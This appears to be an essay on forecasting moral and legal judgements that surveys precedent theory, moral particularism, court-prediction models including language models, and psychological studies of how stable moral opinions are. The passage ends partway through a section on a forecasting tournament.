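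Critics object that if some past decisions were wrong, a principle that accounts for all of them must be wrong too, and they ask why a judge should apply it to new cases. According to Lamond, a common answer is that a flawed principle can still carry some weight in a legal system if it explains the cases and is close to the correct principle. Even if that answer succeeds, integrity is a requirement on political communities and gives an individual no reason to keep a moral opinion she no longer believes. Integrity is also an uncertain guide for predicting court decisions, because two judges who agree about which principles fit past decisions can disagree about which of those principles is morally best.

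Reflective equilibrium, a method proposed by John Rawls, applies to an individual's own judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It starts from *considered judgements*, the ones a person makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that account for those judgements, and revises the judgements or the principles until they agree. Suppose she is sure that a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five with his organs, but is also drawn to the principle that one should always save the most lives. She can narrow the principle to keep her judgement, or give up the judgement if she finds the arguments for the principle convincing enough.

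Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, as only "provisional fixed points". Catherine Elgin gives initial judgements a presumption in their favour. Michael DePaul gives them no priority, and allows that someone might be convinced by Marx or Nietzsche and abandon much of what she used to believe. Both accept that later judgements can override earlier ones. Lamond compares reflective equilibrium with how lawyers extract principles from a body of cases, and notes that in law the decided cases are either immune from revision or highly resistant to it.

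The choice of starting judgements could also mislead a forecaster. Another encyclopedia entry titled *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people using the method first drop judgements that are unstable over time. Someone's considered judgements will therefore look more stable than her moral judgements in general.

### The case against carrying reasons from one case to the next

Jonathan Dancy defends moral particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, he argues that nothing about one case guarantees what will matter in another.

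Dancy begins with reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue, and no longer even a weak reason to think it is red. Reasons for action can also reverse. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but can count in its favour for somebody who wants to protest against a law that interferes with private life. Dancy calls this variability the *holism* of reasons. A feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another and be irrelevant in a third.

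He then argues that moral reasons work like other reasons. Nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral, so it would be odd if moral reasons followed a logic of their own. He also gives two moral examples. A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but a person could promise not to keep her next three promises. It is considerate to wipe the sweat from someone's brow, but if he is sweating because he is torturing a prisoner, his discomfort gives nobody a reason to relieve it.

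One could accept that reasons vary in these odd cases and still think that a single ordinary case shows us that promises always count. The philosopher W. D. Ross held a view of this kind. Its usual defence is that a feature matters in a case if it would settle the question were it the only relevant feature, and that a feature that passes this test in one case passes it in every case. Dancy replies that some features matter only when others do too. He compares the test to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by asking how the match would have gone with no other players on the field.

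If Dancy is right, people who know that a feature mattered in an old case may infer only that it might matter in a new one, and they need to check whether it does.

Suppose a town council permits a street party that will keep a resident awake, reasoning that the crowd's pleasure outweighs the disturbance. The same crowd then asks to jeer at an unpopular man outside his house. This would also keep a resident awake, and the crowd would enjoy it just as much. If the council records only pleasure and disturbance, then under the reason model of precedent it must permit the jeering, because the two cases contain the same factors. But the crowd would be enjoying the man's distress, which makes the jeering worse.

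The example breaks the model's assumption that each factor always favours the same side. The council could add cruelty as a new factor against the event, distinguish the party and refuse permission. It would then reach the right answer but still count the crowd's pleasure in the crowd's favour, so a crowd that enjoyed jeering more would seem to have a stronger claim.

### The generalist reply

Generalists hold that moral thought does depend on principles. Hooker (1999) argues in *Moral Particularism—Wrong and Bad* that cases like the jeering crowd show only that someone has described a feature too broadly. Pleasure in general can count for or against an act, but non-sadistic pleasure always counts for it and sadistic pleasure always counts against it. If the council had recorded that the party would give non-sadistic pleasure, its ruling would not have covered the jeering. Hooker also argues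 that benefiting people and promoting justice always count in an act's favour, even when other reasons outweigh them.

Dancy replies that such refinements have no obvious stopping point. A promise is a reason unless what one promised was immoral, or somebody extracted the promise by threats, and so on. He also denies that the longer description is itself a reason. The fact that nobody threatened me is an *enabling condition*, which allows my promise to count as a reason but doesn't itself count in favour of keeping it.

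A forecaster could accept either analysis, because a record of the enabling conditions would be as useful as a record of refined factors. But people rarely write down conditions that nobody has questioned. The clerk who took the minutes on the street party would not have noted that the crowd took no pleasure in keeping the resident awake. A forecaster would therefore find it hard to make Hooker's repair from the old record alone, though it is easy to make once the jeering crowd has applied.

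Other generalists accept that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, but think these changes follow regular patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge suggest Kant held a view of this kind. On their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness is compatible with Kant's supreme principle, the categorical imperative, and counts for nothing otherwise. They also argue that people can judge new cases well only because a finite number of features matter and a finite number of conditions alter how they matter. Some critics reply that moral skill is less reliable than this argument requires, and can fail in circumstances unlike any the person has met.

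Perhaps only the less basic reasons vary. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples do not involve ultimate reasons. Illegality, for instance, may matter only because breaking a law tends to harm people or treat them unfairly, and harm and unfairness might always count against an act. Crisp finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. If he is right, a forecaster should trust records of people's judgements about suffering more than records of their judgements about obeying the law.

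The two sides disagree about whether promises count in every conceivable case, but a forecaster only needs them to count in nearly all the cases that people actually have to judge. The strange promise not to keep promises is a problem for Ross, but it would hardly affect the accuracy of predictions. Philosophers' examples show that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, but not how often this happens. Ravi Thakral, whose work the same encyclopedia entry discusses, compares moral principles to generalizations such as "mosquitoes have wings" and "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus". People accept both, but the second has far more exceptions. A forecaster needs to know which kind of generalization a moral principle resembles, and only a record of many judgements could show that.

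### When the reasons lose their hold

A past verdict that has no authority of its own predicts later verdicts only while people still accept the reasons behind it. Lamond gives a legal example. The common law long held that a husband could not commit rape against his wife. By the twentieth century lawyers increasingly regarded this rule as archaic and objectionable, and nobody suggested extending it to couples who lived together without marrying. While the rule was binding, a forecaster could expect courts to apply it to husbands, whatever the judges thought of it, but would have been wrong to expect courts to extend it to unmarried couples, because judges extend a rule by analogy only if they find its rationale persuasive. With moral judgements, no binding rule requires people to repeat a past verdict once they stop accepting its rationale.

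If Barber is right that shared moral beliefs determine which facts of a case matter, a change in those beliefs can change what a binding precedent stands for without any court overruling it. He discusses *Gilham v Ministry of Justice*, in which the UK Supreme Court held that a district judge was a "worker" and so had legal protection as a whistle-blower. Lawyers know at once that the judge's sex is irrelevant because they share the belief that employment rights should not normally depend on sex. Lawyers without that belief might have read the same judgment more narrowly.

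People can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, and those reasons can affect whether they later change it. Two people may both oppose the death penalty, one because courts sometimes convict the innocent and the other because she thinks the state should never kill. If forensic evidence became much more reliable, the first might change his mind, but the second would have no reason to. A forecaster who knew only that they opposed the death penalty would make the same prediction for both.

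## Predicting court decisions from earlier ones

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that the law consists of "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He imagined a "bad man" who has no interest in morality and studies old cases only to learn what the courts will do to him. Stiglitz (2026) notes in *The Predictable Court* that this view has an awkward consequence, because if law is only what people can predict, there is less law wherever they predict badly.

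The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this describes the law only as an outsider sees it. A judge deciding whether a will is valid treats the rules about wills as reasons to decide one way or the other. A forecast of her own ruling would give her no such reason.

Hart's objection concerns what law is, and outsiders can still try to predict the judge, either by following her reasoning from statutes and precedents or by ignoring her reasoning and looking for patterns in her past votes. Researchers have tried both, mostly on the US Supreme Court, which usually has to affirm or reverse a lower court's ruling.

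### A statistical model against legal experts

Before the Supreme Court heard argument in the cases of its 2002 term, a team of political scientists and lawyers published two sets of forecasts, one from a statistical model and one from legal experts. The team built the model from all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*). The model used six facts about each case: the appeals court it came from, its subject area, the kind of party appealing, the kind of party opposing the appeal, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the appealing party claimed that a law or practice was unconstitutional.

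The team used these facts to build a classification tree for each justice, a series of simple questions that ends in a predicted vote. The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor predicted that she would vote to reverse a liberal ruling on civil rights. That term the Court heard challenges to the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan's law school and its undergraduate college. The six facts were the same in both cases, so the tree predicted that she would vote against the university both times. She voted against the undergraduate policy but for the law school's. The policies used race in different ways, but the six facts did not cover that difference.

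Of the 83 experts, 71 were academics and 12 were appellate lawyers, and 38 had clerked for Supreme Court justices. Each made predictions only in their own field and could consult anything they liked. Even so, only 59.1% of their 171 predictions of case outcomes were correct, while the model was right in 75.0% of the 68 cases. The experts' majority view was still less accurate than the model, as it was right in 40 cases, wrong in 21 and tied in seven.

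The experts predicted individual votes about as well as the model did (67.9% correct against 66.7%). The model predicted outcomes better largely because it was better at predicting O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote. The experts were best at predicting the most liberal and most conservative justices, whose votes seldom decided a close case.

The contest did not include a simple baseline. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* reports that the Court reversed the lower court in 63% of cases over 35 recent terms. If 2002 was a typical term, someone who predicted "reverse" every time would have beaten the experts, and the model's advantage over that baseline would have been about twelve percentage points.

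The experts did better than the model in cases about the powers of courts, which often depend on narrow points of procedure. One of these, *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, was about whether the wording of a statute stopped an employer from moving a lawsuit to federal court. The model predicted a 5–4 reversal, but all three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm unanimously. Martin and colleagues suggest that such cases depend on statutory text and precedent, which only the experts could read. There were only eight such cases, however. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004), a longer account of the same contest, reports that the model did particularly well in cases about economic activity.

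### Two centuries of votes

Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman wanted a model that would work for any set of justices, because one built for nine particular justices stops working when one of them leaves. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, they tested their model on about 28,000 cases and 240,000 votes from 1816 to 2015. The model was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from different random parts of the data and averages their predictions. Its inputs included the origin, parties and subject of each case, how often each justice had voted to reverse or had dissented, and how far the justice's past votes lay to the left or right of the lower court's ruling.

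The model correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of votes. A baseline that always chose the most common result of the previous ten years was right on 67.5% of cases and 66.2% of votes. The extra information the model used therefore improved accuracy by less than three percentage points on cases and almost six on votes.

The researchers also tried a baseline that always predicted the most common result in the Court's entire history. For most of that history the Court affirmed more often than it reversed, but in recent decades it has mostly reversed. The baseline kept predicting "affirm", so it had done badly for fifty years. Using about the last ten years of decisions worked better than using a longer or shorter record.

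Their own model also had trouble with recent changes. It beat the baselines for more than a century, but after John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005, it did less well against the ten-year baseline and the rule of always predicting reversal. The researchers could not tell whether the Court had changed in some lasting way.

### How accurate forecasts are now

Until recently, crowds predicted Supreme Court decisions better than any model. Many of these people play FantasySCOTUS, an online league that Blackman launched in 2009. He writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that the best players got up to 85% of cases right. In the term that began in October 2024, the crowd as a whole got 76% of cases and 80% of the justices' votes right.

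Stiglitz tested a language model on the same term, and it predicted 82% of cases and 74% of votes correctly. He had trained it further on lower-court rulings, the parties' written arguments and transcripts of oral argument, from a collection of about a thousand Supreme Court cases going back to 2010. The model beat the crowd on cases but not on votes. A term has only fifty or sixty cases, so it led by about three cases, and another term could easily reverse that.

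Language models without this extra training may do about as well. In work cited by Stiglitz, Amit Haim and colleagues prompted several general-purpose models, which predicted between 76% and 82% of the previous term's cases correctly, slightly fewer than the human crowd that year. The best methods now get roughly four cases in five right. Always picking the party that brought the appeal has historically been right at least 66% of the time, according to Legalytics, a newsletter on court statistics.

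Stiglitz also found that his model's stated probabilities closely matched how often the outcomes happened. Its accuracy varied a great deal by type of case, and criminal procedure cases were especially hard to predict. The model correctly predicted 90% of the Court's most controversial decisions, which it tends to leave until June. Stiglitz thinks this is because such cases tend to divide the justices along familiar ideological lines. If he is right, a forecaster who knows the judges may find it easier to predict their decisions on morally charged questions than on technical ones.

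### When the answer leaks into the test

Some impressive results come from tests that give away part of the answer. Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues (2016) tried to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find that a state had violated someone's rights. They used 584 judgments, half of which found a violation, so guessing would have been right half the time. Their model read each judgment with the verdict removed and was right in 79% of cases.

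But judges write that text after they have decided. A court may describe a prisoner's cell in detail if it has found his treatment degrading, or dwell on the gaps in his evidence if it has rejected his complaint. A model can detect such differences and so recognise a decision the judges have already made. Aletras and colleagues knew that the published text was only a rough substitute for what the applicants had submitted.

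Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling (2020) studied the same court and found that accuracy depended on the choice of test cases. Their models averaged 75% accuracy across nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights when earlier and later cases were mixed. When the models predicted later cases from earlier ones, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. Stiglitz gives a similar warning about a Supreme Court model by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues, which reached 74% accuracy on randomly chosen test cases.

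*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* removes the document that records how a case ended, along with everything else filed on or after the same date, to keep the outcome out of the inputs. Stiglitz goes further and leaves out how long the Court took to decide, because a divided court may take longer. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman had included that delay, reasoning that a forecaster can keep updating a prediction while waiting for the ruling.

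Editing the inputs does not stop a language model from recalling a ruling in its training data. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten current models the facts and central question of 110 Supreme Court cases without naming the justices. On average, the models gave the Court's answer 90.9% of the time, while always choosing the more frequent answer would have been right 57.3% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly recalling the rulings. If so, the models' accuracy does not show that they forecast better than the human crowd, even though it is far higher than the crowd's.

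They then devised a test in which recall was less useful. Each case had one majority opinion and one dissent, and the models had to predict the position of each opinion's author. The models received a profile of the author's legal outlook, drawn from that justice's earlier opinions, but not the justice's name. A model that only recalled the ruling would be right about the majority and wrong about the dissent, scoring 50%. With the profiles, the models averaged 61.7%, and the best reached 71.2%. The profiles helped, though a model might sometimes have identified the justice from the profile.

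### Do the models use precedent?

Martin and colleagues call their model "essentially nonlegal". It learned from 628 earlier decisions but had no information about the Court's reasons, so it did not use the decisions as precedents as a lawyer would. A decision protecting a newspaper and one protecting a protester might share a principle, but the model could connect them only through features such as subject area and the parties involved.

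Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011), in *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes*, predicted each justice's vote from how the other eight voted in the same case and how all nine had voted before, without using the content of the cases. *DRAssist* (2025) reports that the method predicted 83% of votes correctly. The method can't forecast a decision, because the other eight votes become public at the same time as the ninth. But it shows that a justice's vote depends heavily on facts about the justices that are unrelated to the dispute. Medvedeva and her colleagues found something similar in Europe, where a model given only the judges' surnames was right 65% of the time.

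Modern language models can read precedents but do not necessarily rely on them. According to *Predicting the Court* (2026), much of their accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes reflects the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than legal analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court then decided on narrow, often technical grounds. The statistical model made a similar mistake in *Breuer*.

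The profiles that Zheng and colleagues used allow a more direct check. Each profile contained a justice's ratings on fourteen questions, such as whether courts should follow the text of a law or its purpose. Giving the models only the justice's attitude to precedent slightly reduced their accuracy. The full profiles improved accuracy by 11.9 points, and removing the question closest to political ideology reduced that gain only to 10.1 points, which suggests that political outlook did not explain all of it. However, the remaining questions cover matters on which liberal and conservative justices tend to differ, so they may have carried much of the same information.

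The Supreme Court mostly hears cases in which precedents conflict or leave the answer open. Where precedents clearly settle a dispute, the losing side has little reason to pay for an appeal and the Court has little reason to hear it. It is therefore unsurprising that facts about the judges predict the Court's decisions better than past rulings do. These results do not show that precedent has little influence on courts in general.

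### Overruling

A precedent is least useful to a forecaster when a court is about to overrule it. The political scientist David Schultz found that the Supreme Court overturned its own constitutional precedents 145 times between 1789 and 2020, equal to about 0.6% of the 25,544 cases it decided in that period. His count leaves out precedents about the meaning of ordinary statutes, which would make the total somewhat higher.

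Overall accuracy is a poor measure for such rare events. If a court overrules a precedent in 6 of 1,000 cases, a forecaster who never predicts an overruling is right 99.4% of the time but misses all six. Another forecaster might issue 30 warnings and catch four of the six. With 26 false alarms and two misses, she would be right only 97.2% of the time, but she would be far more useful to someone worried about a particular precedent.

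The models described above predict whether the Court will reverse a lower court, not whether it will overrule its own precedent. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), six justices voted to reverse a lower court that had blocked Mississippi's ban on most abortions after fifteen weeks, but only five of them voted to overrule *Roe v. Wade*. The sixth, Chief Justice Roberts, would have upheld the ban without deciding whether to abandon the right to abortion altogether. Correctly predicting all six votes to reverse would therefore not have shown whether the Court would overrule *Roe*.

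James Spriggs and Thomas Hansford (2001) found that the Court had been more likely to overrule a precedent as its ideology moved away from that precedent. This helps explain past overrulings, but a forecaster would also have to predict the Court's future ideology. Three justices in the *Dobbs* majority, which overruled *Roe*, joined the Court between 2017 and 2020, after two justices died and one retired. Someone forecasting in 2015 whether *Roe* would be overruled would have needed to predict those vacancies and the result of the 2016 presidential election.

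Martin and colleagues thought that statistical models could in principle predict the legal rule a court will announce, as well as which side will win. Researchers would first need a reliable way to code legal arguments.

### Should judges forecast their own condemnation?

Some legal scholars want judges to predict future moral judgements. Rice (2023), in *Judicial Moral Prophecy*, notes that American judges of all political persuasions now describe some old decisions as shameful, such as *Dred Scott* (1857), which held that Black Americans could not be citizens, and *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld racial segregation. Hardly anyone now cares how skilfully those decisions were reasoned. Rice concludes that judges should consider which of today's rulings later generations will find abhorrent, and try to avoid them.

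He argues that a court loses public respect when its decisions become morally intolerable, and that it will eventually have to overrule them. He does not assume that later generations will be right. He would not let judges disobey clear texts, such as the rule that each state has two senators. He also thinks judges should predict condemnation only where they have reason to think a moral dispute is heading towards a settlement.

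The proposal depends on judges being able to predict condemnation at least sometimes. Rice thinks they can learn from two centuries of American moral failures. His main example is Justice John Marshall Harlan, who predicted in his dissent in *Plessy* that the decision would prove as pernicious as *Dred Scott*. Rice also cites a writer who said in 1899 that people would one day be ashamed of having denied women the vote, and another who predicted in 1943 that the internment of Japanese Americans would become a source of shame.

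But Rice also reports confident predictions that failed. In 1870 a senator declared that no party would ever dare to undo the reforms that followed the Civil War. Another said that repealing Prohibition was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail, but the country repealed it in 1933. In 1956 a congressman predicted that a manifesto against school desegregation would become one of the greatest classics. These examples and Harlan's show that such predictions can succeed or fail, but not how often they succeed. To measure that, somebody would have to collect predictions of condemnation without knowing how they turned out, then count how many came true.

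Both sides of a dispute can also draw comparisons with past wrongs. Justice Antonin Scalia predicted in 2000 that a decision protecting a method of abortion would one day be ranked with *Dred Scott*. Other judges have given similar warnings about rulings that restrict rights. The legal scholar Reva Siegel once asked her students whether the Constitution currently permits any practice that their descendants might judge evil, and they could not agree on one.

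In 2014 a federal judge in Florida predicted that the arguments against same-sex marriage would come to look like a pretext for discrimination, as the arguments against interracial marriage already did. A year later the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans on same-sex marriage. The ruling confirmed his reading of the law, but it could take decades to know whether he was right about how people would see the arguments.

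Rice has better evidence that condemnation lasts once nearly everyone shares it. Americans have not revived burning at the stake or gone back to denying married women their own property. This supports predicting that practices almost everybody condemns will stay condemned, but it does not help a judge decide which of today's disputed practices will become as widely condemned.

Rice also observes that conservatives defended many practices that Americans now reject, including slavery, debtors' prisons and male-only voting. His list covers only reforms that lasted and leaves out ones that people later regretted, such as Prohibition, so it can't show how reliably one could forecast by betting against whoever defends the traditional practice. As another exception, he acknowledges that prominent progressives once supported the forced sterilisation of people they considered unfit, while the Catholic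 Church opposed it.

In response to doubts about accuracy, Rice argues that judges often act on uncertain predictions, and that even a small risk of taking part in a moral disaster may be too great. This reply works if only one possible ruling carries that risk. On abortion, each side expects later generations to be appalled by the other, so a cautious judge would still not know which way to rule.

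A court's successful prediction can also be misleading, because the court's ruling may change the opinion it was trying to predict. The legal scholar John Hart Ely, whom Rice cites, observed that such a success "may prove only that the Supreme Court is the Supreme Court". A published prediction by someone with no influence over the result is better evidence.

### From courts to moral opinion

The Supreme Court hears a small and unusual selection of disputes. Parties tend to settle when they can see who would win, and the Court then chooses a few dozen of the remaining cases each year. Stiglitz found that his model's predicted chances of reversal clustered a little above 50%, with few parties certain to lose. An accuracy of about 80% on such cases probably understates how predictable law is as a whole. Testing moral forecasts only on controversies would probably understate how predictable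 moral judgements are too, because it leaves out easy questions such as whether the public will still condemn robbery next year.

Court decisions are also easier to predict than moral judgements in some respects. The justices must give an answer, usually one of two, and they must connect it to a constitution or statute that both sides accept as binding. Nine known people cast the votes, and most have long records. Someone asked for a moral judgement can say that it depends or reject the question, and no agreed text limits the reasons she can give.

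The greatest difference is how far ahead the forecasts look. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman covered two centuries, but they retrained their model at the start of every term, so it never predicted more than about a year ahead. Stiglitz predicted the term immediately after the ones he trained on. These results are good evidence that known people's recent verdicts help to predict their next ones. A forecaster could reasonably try the same approach on a hospital ethics committee with stable membership and a record of its votes. But the results do not show that anyone in 1816, or even in 1990, could have predicted the Court's 2015 decisions.

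## How steady people's moral judgements are and how well people forecast change

Psychologists can test how steady ordinary people's moral judgements are by asking them the same question twice. Court records rarely show whether the same judges would have reached the same verdict a week later, because a court normally decides a case only once.

### The same question a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by causing another person's death. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and give the organs to five others. In another, a visitor to a chemical plant could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. Participants rated each act from 1 (the person definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 meaning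 neither. Six to eight days later they rated the same acts again, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

On average, 49% of the ratings changed, typically by nearly two points. Participants switched sides in 14% of cases and moved onto or off the midpoint in another 11%. A forecast that everybody would stay on the same side, or stay neutral, would have been wrong about a quarter of the time, even though the ratings were only a week apart and concerned the same act.

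People were steadier about some dilemmas than others. Only 8% switched sides on the surgeon dilemma, compared with 20% on the gas dilemma. The changes were spread across many people, with 54% of participants switching sides at least once and only 5% repeating all six ratings.

Careful thought about the dilemmas during the week does not seem to explain most of the changed ratings. If it did, the new opinions should have lasted. The researchers asked a third time after another week and got usable answers from 241 people. Those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than the others to change it again. Only 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking barely predicted who would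 change. This evidence is indirect, because people are often wrong about why they changed their minds.

Growing confidence did not explain the changes either. People who had become surer of their views should have moved towards the ends of the scale, but only 45% of the changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint went in that direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not test whether mood, tiredness or surroundings caused the changes. Some participants may also have answered carelessly, in which case their real moral judgements are steadier than they appear here.

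The dilemmas might also be unusually hard, since their designers meant them to set one moral concern against another. To check this, the researchers compared the correlation between people's first and second answers with published figures for other moral tests and questionnaires. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answers predicted the second perfectly, and 0 that they did not help at all. The dilemmas averaged 0.66, while the other tests ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. Those tests used different scales and longer gaps between answers, so the comparison is rough. An earlier thesis from the same project, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), found that judgements about dilemmas were about as steady as answers to two standard moral questionnaires, though Rehren had expected them to be less steady.

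People's attitudes tend to be steadier when they regard them as moral. Psychologists surveyed students at an American university about alcohol twice, two months apart. Among students who saw their attitude as strongly moral, each extra point of approval in the first survey went with an extra 0.83 of a point in the second, compared with 0.67 among students who saw it as less of a moral matter. The same researchers found this pattern across 19 topics, though its strength varied. A forecaster might therefore do better to ask people whether they consider an issue moral than to assume that all answers about abortion or meat are moral judgements.

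### One person and a thousand

Unsteadiness limits how accurately anyone can predict a person's next verdict. Suppose a woman would say on nine days out of ten that the visitor should divert the gas. A forecaster who knew this could be right 90% of the time by always predicting that answer, but could not do better without knowing what made the tenth day different.

Predicting that she will repeat her last answer works less well, because that may not have been her usual answer. The prediction is right when she gives her usual answer both times (0.9 × 0.9) or her unusual answer both times (0.1 × 0.1), which adds up to 82%. A forecaster who had several of her earlier answers could identify her usual one and get closer to the 90% ceiling.

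Random changes in individual answers mostly cancel out across a population, because roughly as many people switch to approval as away from it. If 500 people usually approve of something and 500 usually disapprove, and each gives their usual answer nine times out of ten, about 180 of them would answer differently from one week to the next. But the percentage who approve would rarely move by more than three points.

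The switches cancel only if they are independent of each other. Anything that pushes everyone in the same direction also changes the percentage, and the order in which people consider cases can do this.

### The case that comes first

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five experiments, with 1,023 participants in total, on whether the order of two similar cases changes people's verdicts. In the first, 199 people imagined being a judge who had to decide whether a hospital patient could lawfully end his life on the premises and donate his organs to two people who would otherwise die. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other.

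Sixty-two percent of the participants who saw the multiple sclerosis case first granted the application, compared with only 39% of those who saw it just after deciding the depression case. A poll could therefore have found majority approval or majority disapproval of the multiple sclerosis application, depending on which case it asked about first. Most people refused the depression application in either order.

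People may have refused the second application to be consistent with having refused the first. But the second experiment produced the opposite pattern. Participants acted as jurors in a case based on a real Victorian trial, in which starving sailors in a lifeboat had killed and eaten a crewmate. In one version the captain and mate secretly chose the apprentice, and in the other the crew drew lots and the captain lost. When the apprentice's case came first, 71% of participants convicted. When it came after the captain's case, in which they tended to acquit, 82% convicted. That difference could have been chance, but in a third experiment the figures were 71% and 92%, a difference much less likely to be due to chance.

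The researchers suspected that the captain's case had made people realise that the sailors could have drawn lots. To test this, they had a prosecutor point it out to a separate group, but the conviction rate barely changed, at 75%. So an earlier case can make the next verdict more or less similar to it, and it is hard to tell in advance which will happen. A forecaster cannot assume that people will try to match their last decision. Participants did not claim to value consistency much either. In the second experiment, 88% preferred to decide each case on its own merits rather than treat similar cases alike.

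Nearly all the participants were laypeople, and experienced judges might be less easily swayed. The effects could still matter a great deal in a system of precedent, where the first of two cases to reach a court can govern the second. In opinion polls, changing the order of the questions from year to year may make moral views appear to shift when they haven't. If the order stays the same, an order effect may bias every result by a similar amount and leave the trend intact.

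Discussion can make individual verdicts easier to predict. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, 85 students discussed the apprentice's case in small groups and agreed on a verdict before giving their own. Only eleven then departed from their group's verdict, so knowing that verdict would have helped a great deal in predicting members' votes. The groups still differed from one another, and 72% of their members voted to convict, the same share as among students who had decided alone. Knowing that people had deliberated would therefore not have helped predict the overall percentage.

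### Settled views and lasting changes

When people change their answers within a few weeks, most seem to be wavering. Over several years they might also change their minds for good, and a forecaster needs to tell the two apart. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tried to do this in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, using 183 questions from the General Social Survey. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed some groups of Americans three times, about two years apart.

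They compared two accounts of how people answer. On the *active updating* account, people start from their previous answer and revise it, so the best guess about the third answer is the second. On the *settled dispositions* account, people have a fixed tendency and their answers vary around it. The first answer is then as informative as the second, and the best guess about the third is the average of the two. Kiley and Vaisey combined these accounts in one equation:

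predicted third answer = *α* + *φβ* × (second answer) + (1 − *φ*)*β* × (first answer)

Here *α* is a constant, *β* measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and *φ* is the share of the weight that goes to the more recent of the two. If *φ* is 0.5, the two earlier answers count equally, as they would if people's views were settled. The closer *φ* is to 1, the stronger the evidence that changes in people's views persist.

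For most questions, *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes were all temporary, about half of them, 129 people, should have given their new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence that anyone had changed their mind permanently, and this question showed more lasting change than three-quarters of the others.

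Answers to about 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. The clearest exception among moral questions was gay rights, where answers to all six questions showed signs of lasting change. On a few topics, younger adults were still revising their views while people over thirty had stopped.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same questions with a method that used all three answers, rather than only predicting the third. They treated each question in each group of respondents as a separate data set, for a total of 536. The settled account fitted better in 71% of these and the updating account in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating account fitted better in every group for only three questions. None of these was about morality; they were about reading a newspaper, going to bars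 and having a gun at home.

These results do not rule out some kinds of lasting change. If everybody moved in the same direction by the same amount, the constant in the 2020 equation would absorb the shift and *φ* would not reveal it. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2025) adds that such methods cannot distinguish a small change in many people from a large change in a few. Four years is also a short time. If a different 1% of people permanently changed their minds in the same direction every two years, opinion would shift by ten points in twenty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that the case for settled views comes from short surveys like these, and conflicts with growing evidence from longer ones that people's attitudes change after major life events.

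Forecasters can still use these findings. The average of an adult's previous answers to a moral question usually predicts her answer a few years later better than her latest answer alone. When a population's opinion shifts, much of the change may come from younger people replacing older ones. Suppose 30% of the oldest adults approve of something, and an equally large group of young adults, 70% of whom approve, gradually replaces them. If each group makes up 15% of the population, overall approval rises by six percentage points without anyone changing their mind.

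American opinion became more favourable to both same-sex marriage and legal marijuana over the same period, but for different reasons. Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals had changed their minds about same-sex marriage, whereas the shift on marijuana came mainly from younger generations replacing older ones. That makes the marijuana trend easier to project, because the next decade's young adults are already alive and pollsters can soon survey them. People who changed their minds about marriage in response to events could do so again.

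### Social scientists against simple rules

Experts might be able to anticipate such events, or at least judge which trends will last. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023) reports the results of a forecasting tournament for social scientists, which the Forecasting Collaborative began in the spring of 2020. The organisers gave each team historical data and asked for monthly forecasts for the following year. The topics were Americans' life satisfaction, the emotions they expressed on social media, their support for the two main parties, political polarization, and bias concerning race and women's careers. 86 teams took part in the first round. Six months later the organisers released new data and ran a second round with 120 teams, some of which updated their earlier forecasts.

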